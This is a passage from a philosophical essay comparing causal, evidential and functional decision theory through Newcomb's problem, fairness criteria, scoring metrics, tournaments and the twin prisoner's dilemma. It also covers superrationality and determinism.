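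One advantage of this reading is that it doesn't require anyone to believe that burning to death is the rational choice, or that a present choice can settle a past forecast. Another is that it fits what Rachel says, since she can wish she had made the commitment without thinking she should now refuse the $1,000. Whether a person could bind herself firmly enough to take Left is a question for psychology.

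A drawback of the commitment reading is that FDT's followers no longer disagree with CDT about Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually present it. Suppose an agent has never thought about the problem, or committed to a choice, until after the predictor has filled the boxes. Under CDT, she has no reason to make a commitment that covers this forecast, because it would come too late to affect what is in the boxes. Under FDT, she should still one-box. Supporters of the commitment reading answer that hardly anyone faces this difficulty in real life, since nobody has been predicting people in enough detail for it to matter, but Newcomb's problem includes a predictor who has done so.

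## Fair problems and a common measure of performance

A predictor can make any decision theory look good by paying the people who follow it. So before we use winnings to compare theories, we need to know which problems to include and how to count the winnings. A score is only useful in this dispute if we can accept it without already assuming that one of the theories is right.

### Rewarding a theory and rewarding an act

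A defender of CDT can compare Newcomb's predictor to one that pays people for following alphabetical decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The defender can then argue that the money followers of EDT and FDT get from Newcomb's predictor supports their theories no more than these payments support the alphabetical theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two replies. The first is that the alphabetical theory gives bad advice in most other problems, which is independent evidence against it. They think the smoking lesion provides similar evidence against EDT, but they don't think anyone has such evidence against FDT. So anyone who dismisses FDT agents' winnings by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality is assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

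Their second reply is that Newcomb's predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box, whatever theory leads her to do so. Even a follower of the alphabetical theory would get the million, because "one-box" comes before "two-box". She would also cooperate with her twin, because "cooperate" comes before "defect". This supports the claim that the predictor is responding to acts, but also means that a worthless theory can get the top score on the two problems that matter most in this debate.

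Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT is therefore unfair. So is one in which he pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that some theory will match or beat all its rivals in fair problems, and they think FDT is a promising candidate.

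It isn't always clear what counts as behaviour in a problem. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, someone who would take both boxes if both were full usually finds the second box empty. She then leaves with $1,000 because of what she would have done if she had seen a million dollars. "Behaviour" must therefore include what the agent would do in situations that don't arise. But two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is also something she might do in a situation that doesn't arise. To call the transparent problem fair and the mind reader unfair, we have to treat seeing a full box and seeing an empty one as two branches of the same problem, and Newcomb's problem as a separate one. That seems reasonable, but the definition gives no rule for deciding which situations belong to the same problem.

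The word "depends" is more problematic. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing whenever it finds Wells's neural property E, which most one-boxers have. An unusual one-boxer who lacks E gets nothing, while a typical one-boxer gets a million. Both took one box, so the outcome doesn't depend only on behaviour in the ordinary causal sense. Even if the predictor models the agent's reasoning, a defender of CDT will say that the money depends on the forecast, which the agent's act can't affect. Newcomb's problem meets the definition only if an accurate forecast counts as depending on the act it forecasts, and CDT gives no weight to that kind of dependence.

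### A game that Fiona always loses

Yudkowsky and Soares admit a further gap in a footnote. Fiona follows FDT and Carl follows CDT. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. For example, suppose each player presses one of two buttons and wins $100 if the copy presses the other. Fiona always presses the same button as her copy, so she never wins, but Carl might. Nobody has false beliefs, and the payment depends only on which button a player presses, yet the follower of FDT does worse than the follower of CDT.

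They think this game is unfair to Fiona, so we should compare her result in it with Carl's result in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an analogous problem that is unfair to another, and they don't know whether an analogous problem always exists.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a general method for constructing a counterexample to any decision theory, which seems to show that every theory is sometimes outperformed. One response is to define equivalence between decision problems in a way that blocks the argument. Skalse warns that such a definition would also affect how we compare theories in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem.

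How Fiona and Carl compare depends on when two players count as facing equivalent problems. If the problems are equivalent when each player faces a copy or a forecast of themselves, Fiona and Carl both lose the button game, so her loss doesn't count against FDT. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona then averages $990,000 and Carl averages $11,000. If the problems are equivalent only when everything outside the players is the same, Carl can beat Fiona at the button game. He also beats her in Newcomb's problem, because he would usually leave with $1,001,000 if he chose from the boxes that the predictor had filled for Fiona.

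If we excuse Fiona's loss by matching each player with her own copy, we also decide Newcomb's problem in her favour. Keeping the surroundings the same for both players favours Carl in Newcomb's problem, but Fiona can still beat him in a game built around a copy of Carl. A defender of CDT can accept this if she doesn't claim that CDT wins everywhere.

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that doing best in a class of problems is weak support for FDT if nobody can define the class or explain why it is interesting. The missing definition alone doesn't seem to defeat the argument for FDT, because we can recognise that the alphabetical theory's predictor is unfair without an exact test. His second, more serious objection is that defenders of CDT think two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who says FDT does better there is assuming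 that their account of expected utility is wrong.

Even a perfect definition of fairness wouldn't meet this objection. It could settle which problems to use, but we would still have to decide how to count the winnings in them. Bomb looks fair, because the predictor responds only to the box it expects the agent to take. But in Bomb, as in XOR blackmail, one choice does better on average across everyone, and the other does better among only the people who find a bomb or get a letter.

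### Whether each theory brings its own score

Everyone can agree on how many dollars a player takes home, but to score a theory or an act, we also have to compare players with one another, or with how they would have done in other circumstances. There are several ways to do this. Suppose that the opaque box is full for half of all players in Newcomb's problem and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Here are three possible scores.

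| How we calculate the score | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of the people who in fact make that choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Average winnings if someone made every player choose that way after the predictor had filled the boxes | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Average winnings if someone turned every player into a person who chooses that way before the predictor examined them | $990,000 | $11,000 |

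The average payoff among people who actually make a given choice corresponds to V, which EDT maximises. The average payoff after an intervention that changes only the choice corresponds to U, which CDT maximises. Changing the players before the forecast is also a causal intervention, but it favours one-boxing because the predictor responds to the change. These calculations are all correct and start from the same facts.

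In the post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed measure of whether one decision theory does better than another, even in a single problem. He thinks that finding one is plausibly as hard as settling which decision theory is right. If each theory amounts to a view about what expected value is, then each theory's advice looks best by its own measure, and someone who says that FDT "outperforms" CDT has already chosen a measure.

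A neutral score may still be possible. Someone might find a reason both sides could accept for preferring one of the three. But that reason couldn't be the winnings, because we can't add them up until we have chosen one.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* is more sceptical. It gives the example of someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. A "Floating Decision Theory" agrees with CDT in every other case but tells her to float gently to the ground. Anyone would rather float than fall, but that is no reason to adopt the theory, because she can't choose to float. The essay argues that when the choices in a thought experiment are very different from ordinary ones, we can't rely on our everyday sense of a "better" choice and must say exactly what we mean by it.

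Each side in Newcomb's problem can accuse the other of judging agents against an outcome they can't achieve. A one-boxer can say that leaving with $1,001,000 isn't a real option when the predictor is nearly perfect. A two-boxer can say that someone whose opaque box is empty can't leave with $1,000,000. Assessing either accusation requires an account of what the agent is able to do.

### Decision theory as an experiment

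In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that we have a reason to choose one way of scoring. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who invents treatments and tests how well they work. He thinks we should judge a decision theory by its results and only afterwards look for the principles behind it, instead of deriving it from principles that seem obvious.

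He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they give the same answer. In standard game theory the two answers are equivalent, so each player should pick at random, which wins half the time. People do much better than that because a large majority say "heads". Schelling concluded that a rule that reliably succeeds in such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

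An experiment measures how one thing, the independent variable, affects another. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary the acts and keep the contents of the boxes the same, in which case everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have got by one-boxing. Or we could vary the theories that people use and let the predictor examine them, in which case those whose theory recommends one-boxing end up far richer. In Greene's view, people who care about causal effects can favor one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whether they want to know the effects of theories or of acts. A defender of EDT can run a third experiment, which varies the acts without controlling for the prediction and so measures only a correlation.

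Nozick originally specified only that the agent in Newcomb's problem has enormous confidence in the predictor. Her confidence could be misplaced, so we can't infer how much money anyone actually wins. Greene therefore replaces each story with an "experimental resolution", a situation in which the agent's credences match the objective chances, which lets us work out the average results. He also assumes that the agent has unlimited time and ability to calculate, and he excludes situations whose rewards essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. He compares such a situation to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who get the drug and none of those who get the placebo.

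This requirement excludes the predictor who rewards the alphabetical theory and allows Newcomb's predictor. But it doesn't obviously exclude the button game that Fiona always loses, because the game's rule refers to what a certain copy does, not to the theory that copy follows. Greene has less need to exclude this game than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because he suspects that no theory does best in every suitable situation. He thinks that the more a theory outperforms others in the situations under study, the better it is as a guide to rationality.

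Varying theories gives clear results in some cases where varying acts doesn't. In Death in Damascus, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has predicted his choice almost infallibly and is waiting for him there. If he expects to go to one city, he should think he would be safer in the other. His estimate of what each act would cause therefore keeps changing as he deliberates, so there is no fixed situation in which to test the acts. We can still test theories, and nearly everyone dies whichever theory they use. In Ahmed's version, the man can pay $1 to base his choice on a coin toss that Death can't predict. Half of those who pay survive and almost nobody else does, so Greene concludes that we want a theory that recommends paying. It is less clear that the act of paying does any good, because going to Damascus after tossing the coin seems to have the same effects as going there without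 tossing it, apart from the lost dollar.

Greene's main reason for testing theories is that it would be odd for rationality to hold people back. If two people have the same goals and abilities, hold accurate beliefs and are equally lucky, he thinks the one who tends to do better is more rational. He also rejects the usual excuse for two-boxers, that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people for being likely to one-box, and it would fill the box the same way if one-boxing were rational. He thinks anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should admit that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

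Many defenders of CDT admit that it would sometimes be better to be irrational, which Wolfgang Schwarz describes as standard lore in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Anyone who accepts this won't find it odd that rationality can be a handicap, so Greene's reason for testing theories will appeal mainly to people who were already dissatisfied with CDT.

Greene's view also gives FDT less support than it might seem to. His experiment begins when the agent can first adopt a theory, and measures what her adopting it causes from then on. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, nothing she adopts can affect it. Greene says an experiment that varied the forecast in such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. FDT recommends one-boxing even then, provided the forecast depends on her decision function in the right way. Defending that advice by its success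 would therefore require a different experiment.

### Tournaments

A more practical suggestion is to program the theories into simulated players and see which win. The post *How can we compare decision theories?* uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly, as a model for such comparisons. *FDT in an Evolutionary Environment* has FDT compete directly with other theories in a simulated evolutionary environment. Simulation is useful because the author must specify exactly what each theory does and how the predictor works.

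The winner depends on which problems the players face, and how often. Suppose a tournament consists of Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, with the payoffs given earlier. Followers of EDT average $979,000 more than followers of CDT in a round of Newcomb's problem, and $1,000 less in a round of the smoking lesion. If half the rounds are Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT finish ahead by an average of $489,000 a round. The two theories tie if one round in 980 is Newcomb's problem, and followers of CDT finish ahead by an average of $510 a round if only one round in 2,000 is. The organiser can also change the winner by changing the stakes.

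We could use the mix of problems that people face in real life, but that mix would vary from place to place and might not include any predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem.

The mix of problems doesn't matter if one theory does at least as well as the others in every problem in the tournament. FDT does so in this tournament, because its followers both one-box and smoke. But the organiser must also decide when each round begins. In Bomb, for example, followers of FDT do worst if every round begins with a bomb already in the box, and best if each round begins before the forecast.

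Most tournaments would begin each round before the forecast, because a programmer has to write the players before a simulated predictor can examine them. Such a tournament measures what happens when someone installs a theory in advance. Defenders of CDT already agree that installing one-boxing in advance is profitable, so they could predict the result of the Newcomb rounds and still think two-boxing is the rational act.

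### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what it means to perform well. He scores theories from the point of view of a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, for instance through education or regulation. A theory's score is the average utility people would have if the policy-maker made everyone follow it.

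In his model of Newcomb's problem, a person's decision theory affects her act, and it may also affect the forecast. The predictor uses other information as well, such as her age, sex and education. Let x be the small sum, which is $1,000 here, and z the large one, which is $1,000,000. If the policy-maker imposes theory d, let a(d) be the probability that a person two-boxes and f(d) the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The score is then

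S(d) = x × a(d) + z × (1 − f(d))

Everyone two-boxes under CDT, so a(CDT) = 1. Everyone one-boxes under EDT if the predictor is accurate enough, so a(EDT) = 0. Write Δ for f(CDT) − f(EDT), which is how much more likely a two-boxing forecast becomes if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. Subtracting one score from the other gives

S(CDT) − S(EDT) = x − z × Δ

CDT therefore has the higher score exactly when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with these sums.

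| Chance of a two-boxing forecast under CDT | Chance of a two-boxing forecast under EDT | Δ | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| 50.05% | 50% | 0.0005 | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |

With a Δ of 0.98, imposing EDT makes people $979,000 richer on average. With a Δ of 0.0005, imposing CDT makes them $500 richer.

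Δ can be small even if the predictor has an excellent record. Suppose people's education strongly influences which theory they follow, and the predictor looks only at their education. Its forecasts will be accurate as long as nobody interferes. If the policy-maker then makes everyone follow EDT without changing their education, the forecasts stay the same, so people give up $1,000 each and gain nothing. A predictor that reads brain activity or eye movements might detect the change and fill more boxes.

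EDT itself recommends one-boxing if the probability of a two-boxing forecast is higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers by more than x/z. This difference is a correlation, whereas Δ, which has the same threshold, is a causal effect. If the correlation is strong and the effect is zero, followers of EDT will one-box even though a policy-maker would do better to impose CDT. This is much like Wells's Bluecomb, where an observer rewarded people for having blue eyes and not for anything they decided.

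Greene finds the same threshold in a theory by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, under which people should follow the strategy they would have chosen for themselves before they had any evidence. On a causal reading, the best strategy depends on the probability that the predictor has not yet made its forecast. With a nearly perfect predictor, the theory recommends two-boxing if that probability is below 0.001.

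Sjölander also proves some general results under two assumptions. The first is that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise. He admits that this is slightly circular for EDT, because there is no fact about how well people who do each act fare until people have acted. The second is that a person's theory affects her utility only through what she does. Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT and any other theory that has everyone do the same thing.

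Sjölander's own theory, personal decision theory, scores at least as well as any other. It tells each person to maximise what she expects her own utility would be, while CDT, as he defines it, maximises the average for the population. If smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for the rest, everyone smokes under CDT and 60% get the better outcome. Under personal decision theory, only those 60% smoke, so everyone gets the better outcome. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the assumption of correct beliefs means that each follower of the theory knows exactly what every act would bring her. Sjölander also suspects that some philosophers already understand CDT this way. Lewis's formula, for example, uses the agent's own credences about how things depend on what she does.

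Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption whenever Δ isn't zero, because a person's theory then affects how much money the predictor leaves for her as well as which boxes she takes. The general results therefore don't show that CDT or personal decision theory does best in this problem. Both theories recommend two-boxing, and they get the same score because Sjölander assumes that theories that always lead to the same act also lead to the same forecasts. FDT and EDT also get the same score here, for the same reason.

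Sometimes a theory that tells people to choose at random scores higher than one that tells them to one-box or one that tells them to two-box. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely, and forecasts one-boxing if the two are equally likely. People who toss a fair coin will always get the million and will get the extra $1,000 half the time, for an average of $1,000,500. In Sjölander's general treatment, random choice can be best when the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises slowly at first, and then faster, as people become more likely to two-box.

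His model shows that we can't work out which theory is better to impose from the predictor's accuracy alone. We also need to know what would happen to the forecasts if people changed how they decide. That is a factual question, and people who disagree about rationality could agree on the answer.

But someone who judges acts by their effects can accept all the calculations and still reject the score. The woman in front of the boxes is making only her own choice, not setting a policy. Even if Δ is 0.98, the forecast of her choice has already been made, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one. She can consistently support teaching one-boxing in schools and take both boxes herself. Some defenders of EDT will also reject the score, because when Δ is zero it ignores the correlation between choices and forecasts. Sjölander's measure is objective, as he claims, in the sense that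 it depends on facts about the population and not on anyone's credences, but it isn't neutral, because it counts only the effects of imposing a theory.

Imposing a theory on everyone also changes how the people an agent deals with behave. Sjölander leaves such interactions for future work, but they would matter a great deal in a prisoner's dilemma. If a policy-maker made everyone follow a theory that recommends cooperating, each player would get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, even if the players were strangers with nothing in common. Few people would conclude from this that it is rational for a selfish person to cooperate with a stranger who is free to defect. To use this score in favour of cooperating with a twin, we would need to explain why the twin's choice should change along with the agent's when nobody has imposed a theory on either of them.

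## What makes the other prisoner a twin

A policy-maker can make two strangers act alike by imposing the same theory on both. Nobody does this in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the players can't influence each other, so something else has to explain why they choose alike. Writers on the problem have had different explanations in mind, some of which make the agent's choice only weak evidence about her twin's, while others make it impossible for the two choices to differ.

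### From genetic twins to identical programs

Sharing genes isn't enough to make the other prisoner a twin in the sense the problem requires. Identical twins can have read different books about decision theory, and the agent's choice is evidence about her sister's only to the extent that their genes influence this choice. If the genes work through a trait that she can notice in herself, such as generosity, Eells's tickle defence also applies, and EDT then recommends defecting.

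People can also tend to choose alike without their choices being evidence about each other. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes Robert Stalnaker recalling his first reaction to Newcomb's problem. He thought almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by predicting two-boxing for everybody. A one-boxer would gain nothing from that predictor, despite its accuracy.

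The same thing can happen with two prisoners. Suppose 99% of people defect, and two strangers choose independently. They will choose alike about 98% of the time. But if one cooperates, the other is still 99% likely to defect, so cooperating has a V of $10,000 and defecting has a V of $11,000. EDT therefore recommends defecting, even though the two are almost certain to choose alike.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a closer likeness, in which the twins weigh the same considerations in the same way. According to Schmidt-Petri, the game itself provides this kind of likeness, because the two players face the same payoffs and will behave alike if both try to maximise their winnings. This assumes that the considerations determine the choice and that neither player makes a mistake. For example, Schelling's two players, who had to name the same side of a coin, were also in identical situations, but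 they would match only half the time if they picked at random.

The strictest version removes these gaps by making the players computer programs. Someone copies a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and gives both systems exactly the same inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for even a light signal to reveal one system's choice to the other before it chooses.

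Unless a computer malfunctions, these two systems will do everything alike, including making the same mistakes and acting on the same whims. If one writes a message on its whiteboard, the same message appears on the other's. Neither could make the boards differ, even for a prize of $10 million. Tossing a simulated coin wouldn't help, because both coins would land the same way. The tickle defence fails here because, whatever the agent notices about itself, it should remain certain that the other system will choose as it does.

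Small differences between the twins' situations can make their choices less correlated. Hats of different colours probably wouldn't matter, but a light that shows one twin that the other has already chosen might. Some people who would have cooperated without the light would see it, think that they can't affect the other twin's choice, and decide that they may as well defect. The twins' choices would still be correlated only if the light didn't change their reasoning in this way.

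### How likely a match has to be

Let c be the agent's credence that her twin cooperates, supposing that she cooperates, and let d be her credence that her twin defects, supposing that she defects. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the evidential expected utilities are

V(cooperate) = $1,000,000 × c

V(defect) = $1,000,000 × (1 − d) + $1,000

Cooperating has the higher V when c + d is greater than 1.001. The average of c and d is then above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Here are some results when c and d are equal.

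| Chance that the twin chooses as she does | V of cooperating | V of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis stated the threshold as an average because the two credences can differ. If c is 0.9 and d is only 0.2, most defectors meet a cooperator, but EDT still recommends cooperating because its expected payoff is $900,000, compared with $801,000 for defecting. For the two strangers, c is 0.01 and d is 0.99, so the average is exactly 0.5 and EDT recommends defecting against a stranger who will almost certainly do the same.

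The threshold is so low because the agent gives up only $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000. The threshold is higher with the textbook's prison sentences. If the two prisoners make the same choice with probability m, each expects 5m years if she confesses and 8 − 7m years if she stays silent, so EDT recommends silence only when m is above two thirds.

CDT has no such threshold, since it recommends defecting no matter how likely a match is. Lewis accepted this even for partners who are certain they will decide alike.

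### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Lewis used the low threshold in his argument that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it. If a prisoner leaves it, the other one gets $1,000,000. Each prisoner's situation has three features:

1. She can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. She may also get $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it.
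3. She gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

An agent in Newcomb's problem is in the same situation, except that she gets the million if and only if someone predicted that she would leave the thousand. Lewis argued that this difference is superficial. The prediction doesn't have to come before her choice, since all that matters is that she can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could justify one.

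A good way to predict whether someone will take the thousand is to put a replica of her in the same predicament and see what it does. Lewis allowed for many kinds of replica, including an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus. The replica doesn't have to be very accurate, because the threshold is so low. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. So when the million depends on his choice, it depends on a process that could have been used to predict hers.

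If Lewis is right, the evidential argument for cooperating with a twin is the same as the one for one-boxing, and the argument for defecting is the same as the one for two-boxing. He also replied to people who refuse to draw lessons from "goofball cases" like Newcomb's problem that prisoners' dilemmas are common in real life. But the tickle defence may apply to many of these real cases, and where it does, EDT and CDT agree.

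Howard Sobel objected that two prisoners can be nearly certain to choose alike without either choice being evidence about the other, as with the two strangers above. Lewis had allowed for this, granting that EDT and CDT agree when the replica is too unreliable. He thought we could still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem because it has the same three features.

José Luis Bermúdez made a more ambitious objection in 2013. He argued that a prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if each player is very confident that the other is a good replica. But a player that confident can't take seriously the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. Since a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, she can't believe that she is playing one. On this view, the confidence that makes the game resemble Newcomb's problem also stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma.

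In *There are replicas and replicas*, Céspedes (2013) replied that the objection is unsound and that Lewis was right. The objection's obvious weakness is that it assumes the agent must be very confident that the other prisoner will choose as she does, which Lewis never required. If the other prisoner has a 60% chance of choosing as the agent does, the agent can take all four outcomes seriously, and EDT and CDT already disagree about what she should do.

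Bermúdez later added that prisoners choose strategically, each taking the other's reasoning into account, while Newcomb's predictor isn't really a player. This difference is real, but it doesn't enter into either theory's calculation, because V and U depend on the agent's payoffs and on her credences about what the other party does, whatever that party's reasons.

His objection is stronger against perfect twins, because an agent who is certain of a match has ruled out two of the four outcomes. But so has an agent facing an infallible predictor, so this doesn't show that the two problems differ. Both cases raise the question of whether the agent may still reason with the outcomes she has ruled out.

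### Superrationality

A simple argument for cooperating is that the twins are certain to choose alike, so either both will cooperate or both will defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so both should cooperate.

The best-known defender of this reasoning is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thought it applied to rational people in general. In a column from June 1983, included in Hofstadter (1985), he addressed his dilemmas to "superrational thinkers". Demski and his co-writers explain in an encyclopedia entry that Hofstadter coined the term because economists and game theorists already had a well-developed notion of rationality that recommended defecting. They add that he never published a full theory but seems to have wanted players in symmetric games to reason as if they controlled each other's policies.

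Hofstadter denies that this involves any mystical kind of causation. In passages reproduced in the post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he explains that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, it will lead everyone else to cooperate too, because his rational thinking is no different from theirs. He describes this as faith that reasoning is universal.

The belief that all rational players reason alike is hard to justify outside thought experiments. Hofstadter wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to recognise the symmetry of their conflict, but their leaders had no assurance that they reasoned alike. A player who cooperates because of this belief will lose if the other player reasons differently and defects.

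Hofstadter's view also gives a reason to doubt Lewis's claim that the two are the same problem. According to the blog post *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, a superrational agent cooperates with her twin but takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because she and the predictor face different decisions. Whether this is right seems to depend on how the predictor works. If it puts a replica of her in front of a replica of the boxes, she and the replica face the same decision, and she should expect the replica to reason as she does. She would then have the same reason to one-box as to cooperate.

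The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the use of Newcomb's problem to solve the prisoner's dilemma. According to a contributor to the online discussion *How Does Newcomb's Paradox Relate to the Prisoner's Dilemma?*, Binmore objects that the predictor would also have to forecast correctly what the agent would do if she chose irrationally. Applied to Hofstadter, the objection is that he confuses what rational players will do with what they can do.

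Suppose that defecting is rational. Two rational players will then choose alike, because both will defect. But we can't infer from their rationality what one would do if the other cooperated by mistake. Now suppose that cooperating is rational. They will again choose alike, but a player who considered defecting would be considering an irrational act, and she would have no reason to expect her partner to be irrational too. Hofstadter can infer that the players will match once he knows which choice is rational, but he can't use the match to find out which choice that is.

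This is a good reply to Hofstadter, whose players are alike only because they are rational. It is much weaker against the software twins, who would make the same choice even if that choice were irrational.

### Reasoning about an outcome that can't happen

If a follower of CDT is 99% sure that her software twin will defect, she values cooperating at only $10,000, which is $1,000 less than defecting. Yet she is certain that if she cooperates, she will receive exactly $1,000,000. Critics of CDT think it absurd for her to reject cooperating because of a figure that she knows doesn't match what she will get.

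Leslie (1991) imagines a perfect double in another half of the universe. If he throws a stone, his double is sure to throw one as well, so he can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He accepts that it isn't true causation but thinks it is just as good for getting things done. He complains that Lewis didn't accept the force of his own points about replicas.

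A defender of CDT can answer that its figures aren't forecasts. People often reason about things they know won't happen. Someone who is certain that she won't jump off a bridge can still reject jumping because it would kill her. Similarly, an agent can be certain that she and her twin won't choose differently and still believe that she would be $1,000 richer if she alone defected.

The two cases aren't quite alike, though. The woman on the bridge could jump if she decided to, and she knows she won't because she has decided against it. But a software twin can't produce a mismatch whatever it decides. A critic can therefore accept that an agent may consider options it won't take, but deny that it may consider outcomes that none of its options can produce.

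But the critic has to be careful about what "can" means. The program already exists, and given its inputs it will either cooperate or defect. If it will defect, mutual cooperation is just as impossible as a mismatch. So if the agent had to leave out everything impossible, she would have only one outcome to consider and nothing to decide. The critic needs to say that she may consider whatever she hasn't yet ruled out. She knows that the choices will match, but not whether both will be to cooperate or both to defect, so two outcomes remain.

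On this reading, the argument for cooperating relies on what the agent knows about the outcomes, and a defender of CDT already denies that this knowledge settles what the agent should do. If both twins have defected, there are two ways to imagine that one had cooperated. Their program could have been different, in which case both would have cooperated and received $1,000,000 each. Or only one of the computers could have malfunctioned, in which case that twin would have received nothing. The stipulation that the twins are identical doesn't determine which of these we should imagine. Defenders of FDT favour changing the program, while defenders of CDT favour changing only one twin's act.

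### Determinism

If the laws of nature were deterministic, even ordinary people would be in a similar position to the software twins, because the past and the laws would together determine what everyone does. People might still make free choices. *Causal Decision Theory is false* discusses a view on which a person acts freely even though the distant past and the laws together determine her act.

*Decision-making under determinism* shows why determinism is awkward for CDT. An agent can't affect what her twin did yesterday, so under CDT she should keep it fixed when she compares her options. She can't affect the laws of nature either, so she should keep those fixed too. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws allow only one of her options, so she can't consistently keep both fixed and suppose that she takes the other option.

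Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, builds on examples by Ahmed to turn the difficulty into a proof. The proof can be illustrated with an agent who is 90% confident of a deterministic theory and faces two bets. In the first, she wins a prize for raising her hand if the theory is true, or for keeping it down if the theory is false. It seems obvious that she should raise it. The second bet is a Newcomb problem. She gets $1,000,000 if the theory, applied to the distant past, implies that she would raise her hand, and she gets $1,000 for keeping it down. She can't affect the past, so according to CDT she should keep her hand down.

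Suppose she stays 90% confident of the theory whichever act she considers, which would explain why she should raise her hand in the first bet. If she considers raising it, she must then be at least 90% sure that the past was the kind that pays the million. If she considers keeping it down, she can be at most 10% sure of this. In the second bet, raising her hand is therefore worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000, so she should raise it there too. If she instead keeps her credence about the past fixed, keeping her hand down is better in the second bet, but raising it is no longer better in the first. Elga proves that no single set of credences supports both answers that followers of CDT want to give, provided the credences assign zero to contradictory combinations of past, theory and act.

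Fusco accepts the proof but denies that the agent has to use the same credences in both bets. As the agent deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will do one thing or the other, which changes her credence about what the past and the laws led to. The bets offer different prizes, so her deliberation can go differently in each.

In Fusco's example, a woman can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. In one problem, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. She starts out 75% sure that it expected her to stay, so staying has a causal expected utility of $7.50 and going $3.75. On a standard account of deliberation, she becomes increasingly confident that she will stay. In a second problem, she starts with the same credences, but the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and she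 can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is $5 better whatever it predicted, so she becomes confident that she will go.

Someone might insist that she face both problems at once. Her winnings would then be as follows.

| | Predictors expected her to stay | Predictors expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $30 | $0 |
| She goes | $25 | $20 |

Going no longer dominates staying, so a follower of CDT isn't committed to going. Fusco makes the same point about combining Elga's two bets. Keeping the hand down dominates only if the $1,000 for doing so is more than the prize in the bet on the theory.

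Fusco's own version of CDT permits any ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best once the agent is certain she will do it. Cooperating with a perfect twin is not ratifiable, because an agent who is certain that she will cooperate is also certain that her twin will, so she expects $1,000 more from defecting. Defecting is ratifiable, because an agent who is certain that both will defect would expect to get nothing by cooperating.

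So a follower of CDT can have a stable reason to defect, even if she fully believes in determinism. But she still needs to explain how her twin could defect while she cooperated. Either the two are no longer perfect copies, or one of them has broken the laws the other obeys. Fusco considers the general question of whether the past or the laws would have been different if someone had acted otherwise, and thinks her theory doesn't have to answer it.

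That is plausible for the twin prisoner's dilemma, since defecting looks $1,000 better whatever explains the mismatch. It is less plausible for Elga's bet on the theory. Suppose the agent is confident that the theory is true and that the past led her to raise her hand. If she keeps the past fixed and considers keeping her hand down, she has to suppose that the theory is false, and then a bet against it would win. To explain why she should bet on the theory, a follower of CDT seems to need an account of what changes when she imagines acting differently.

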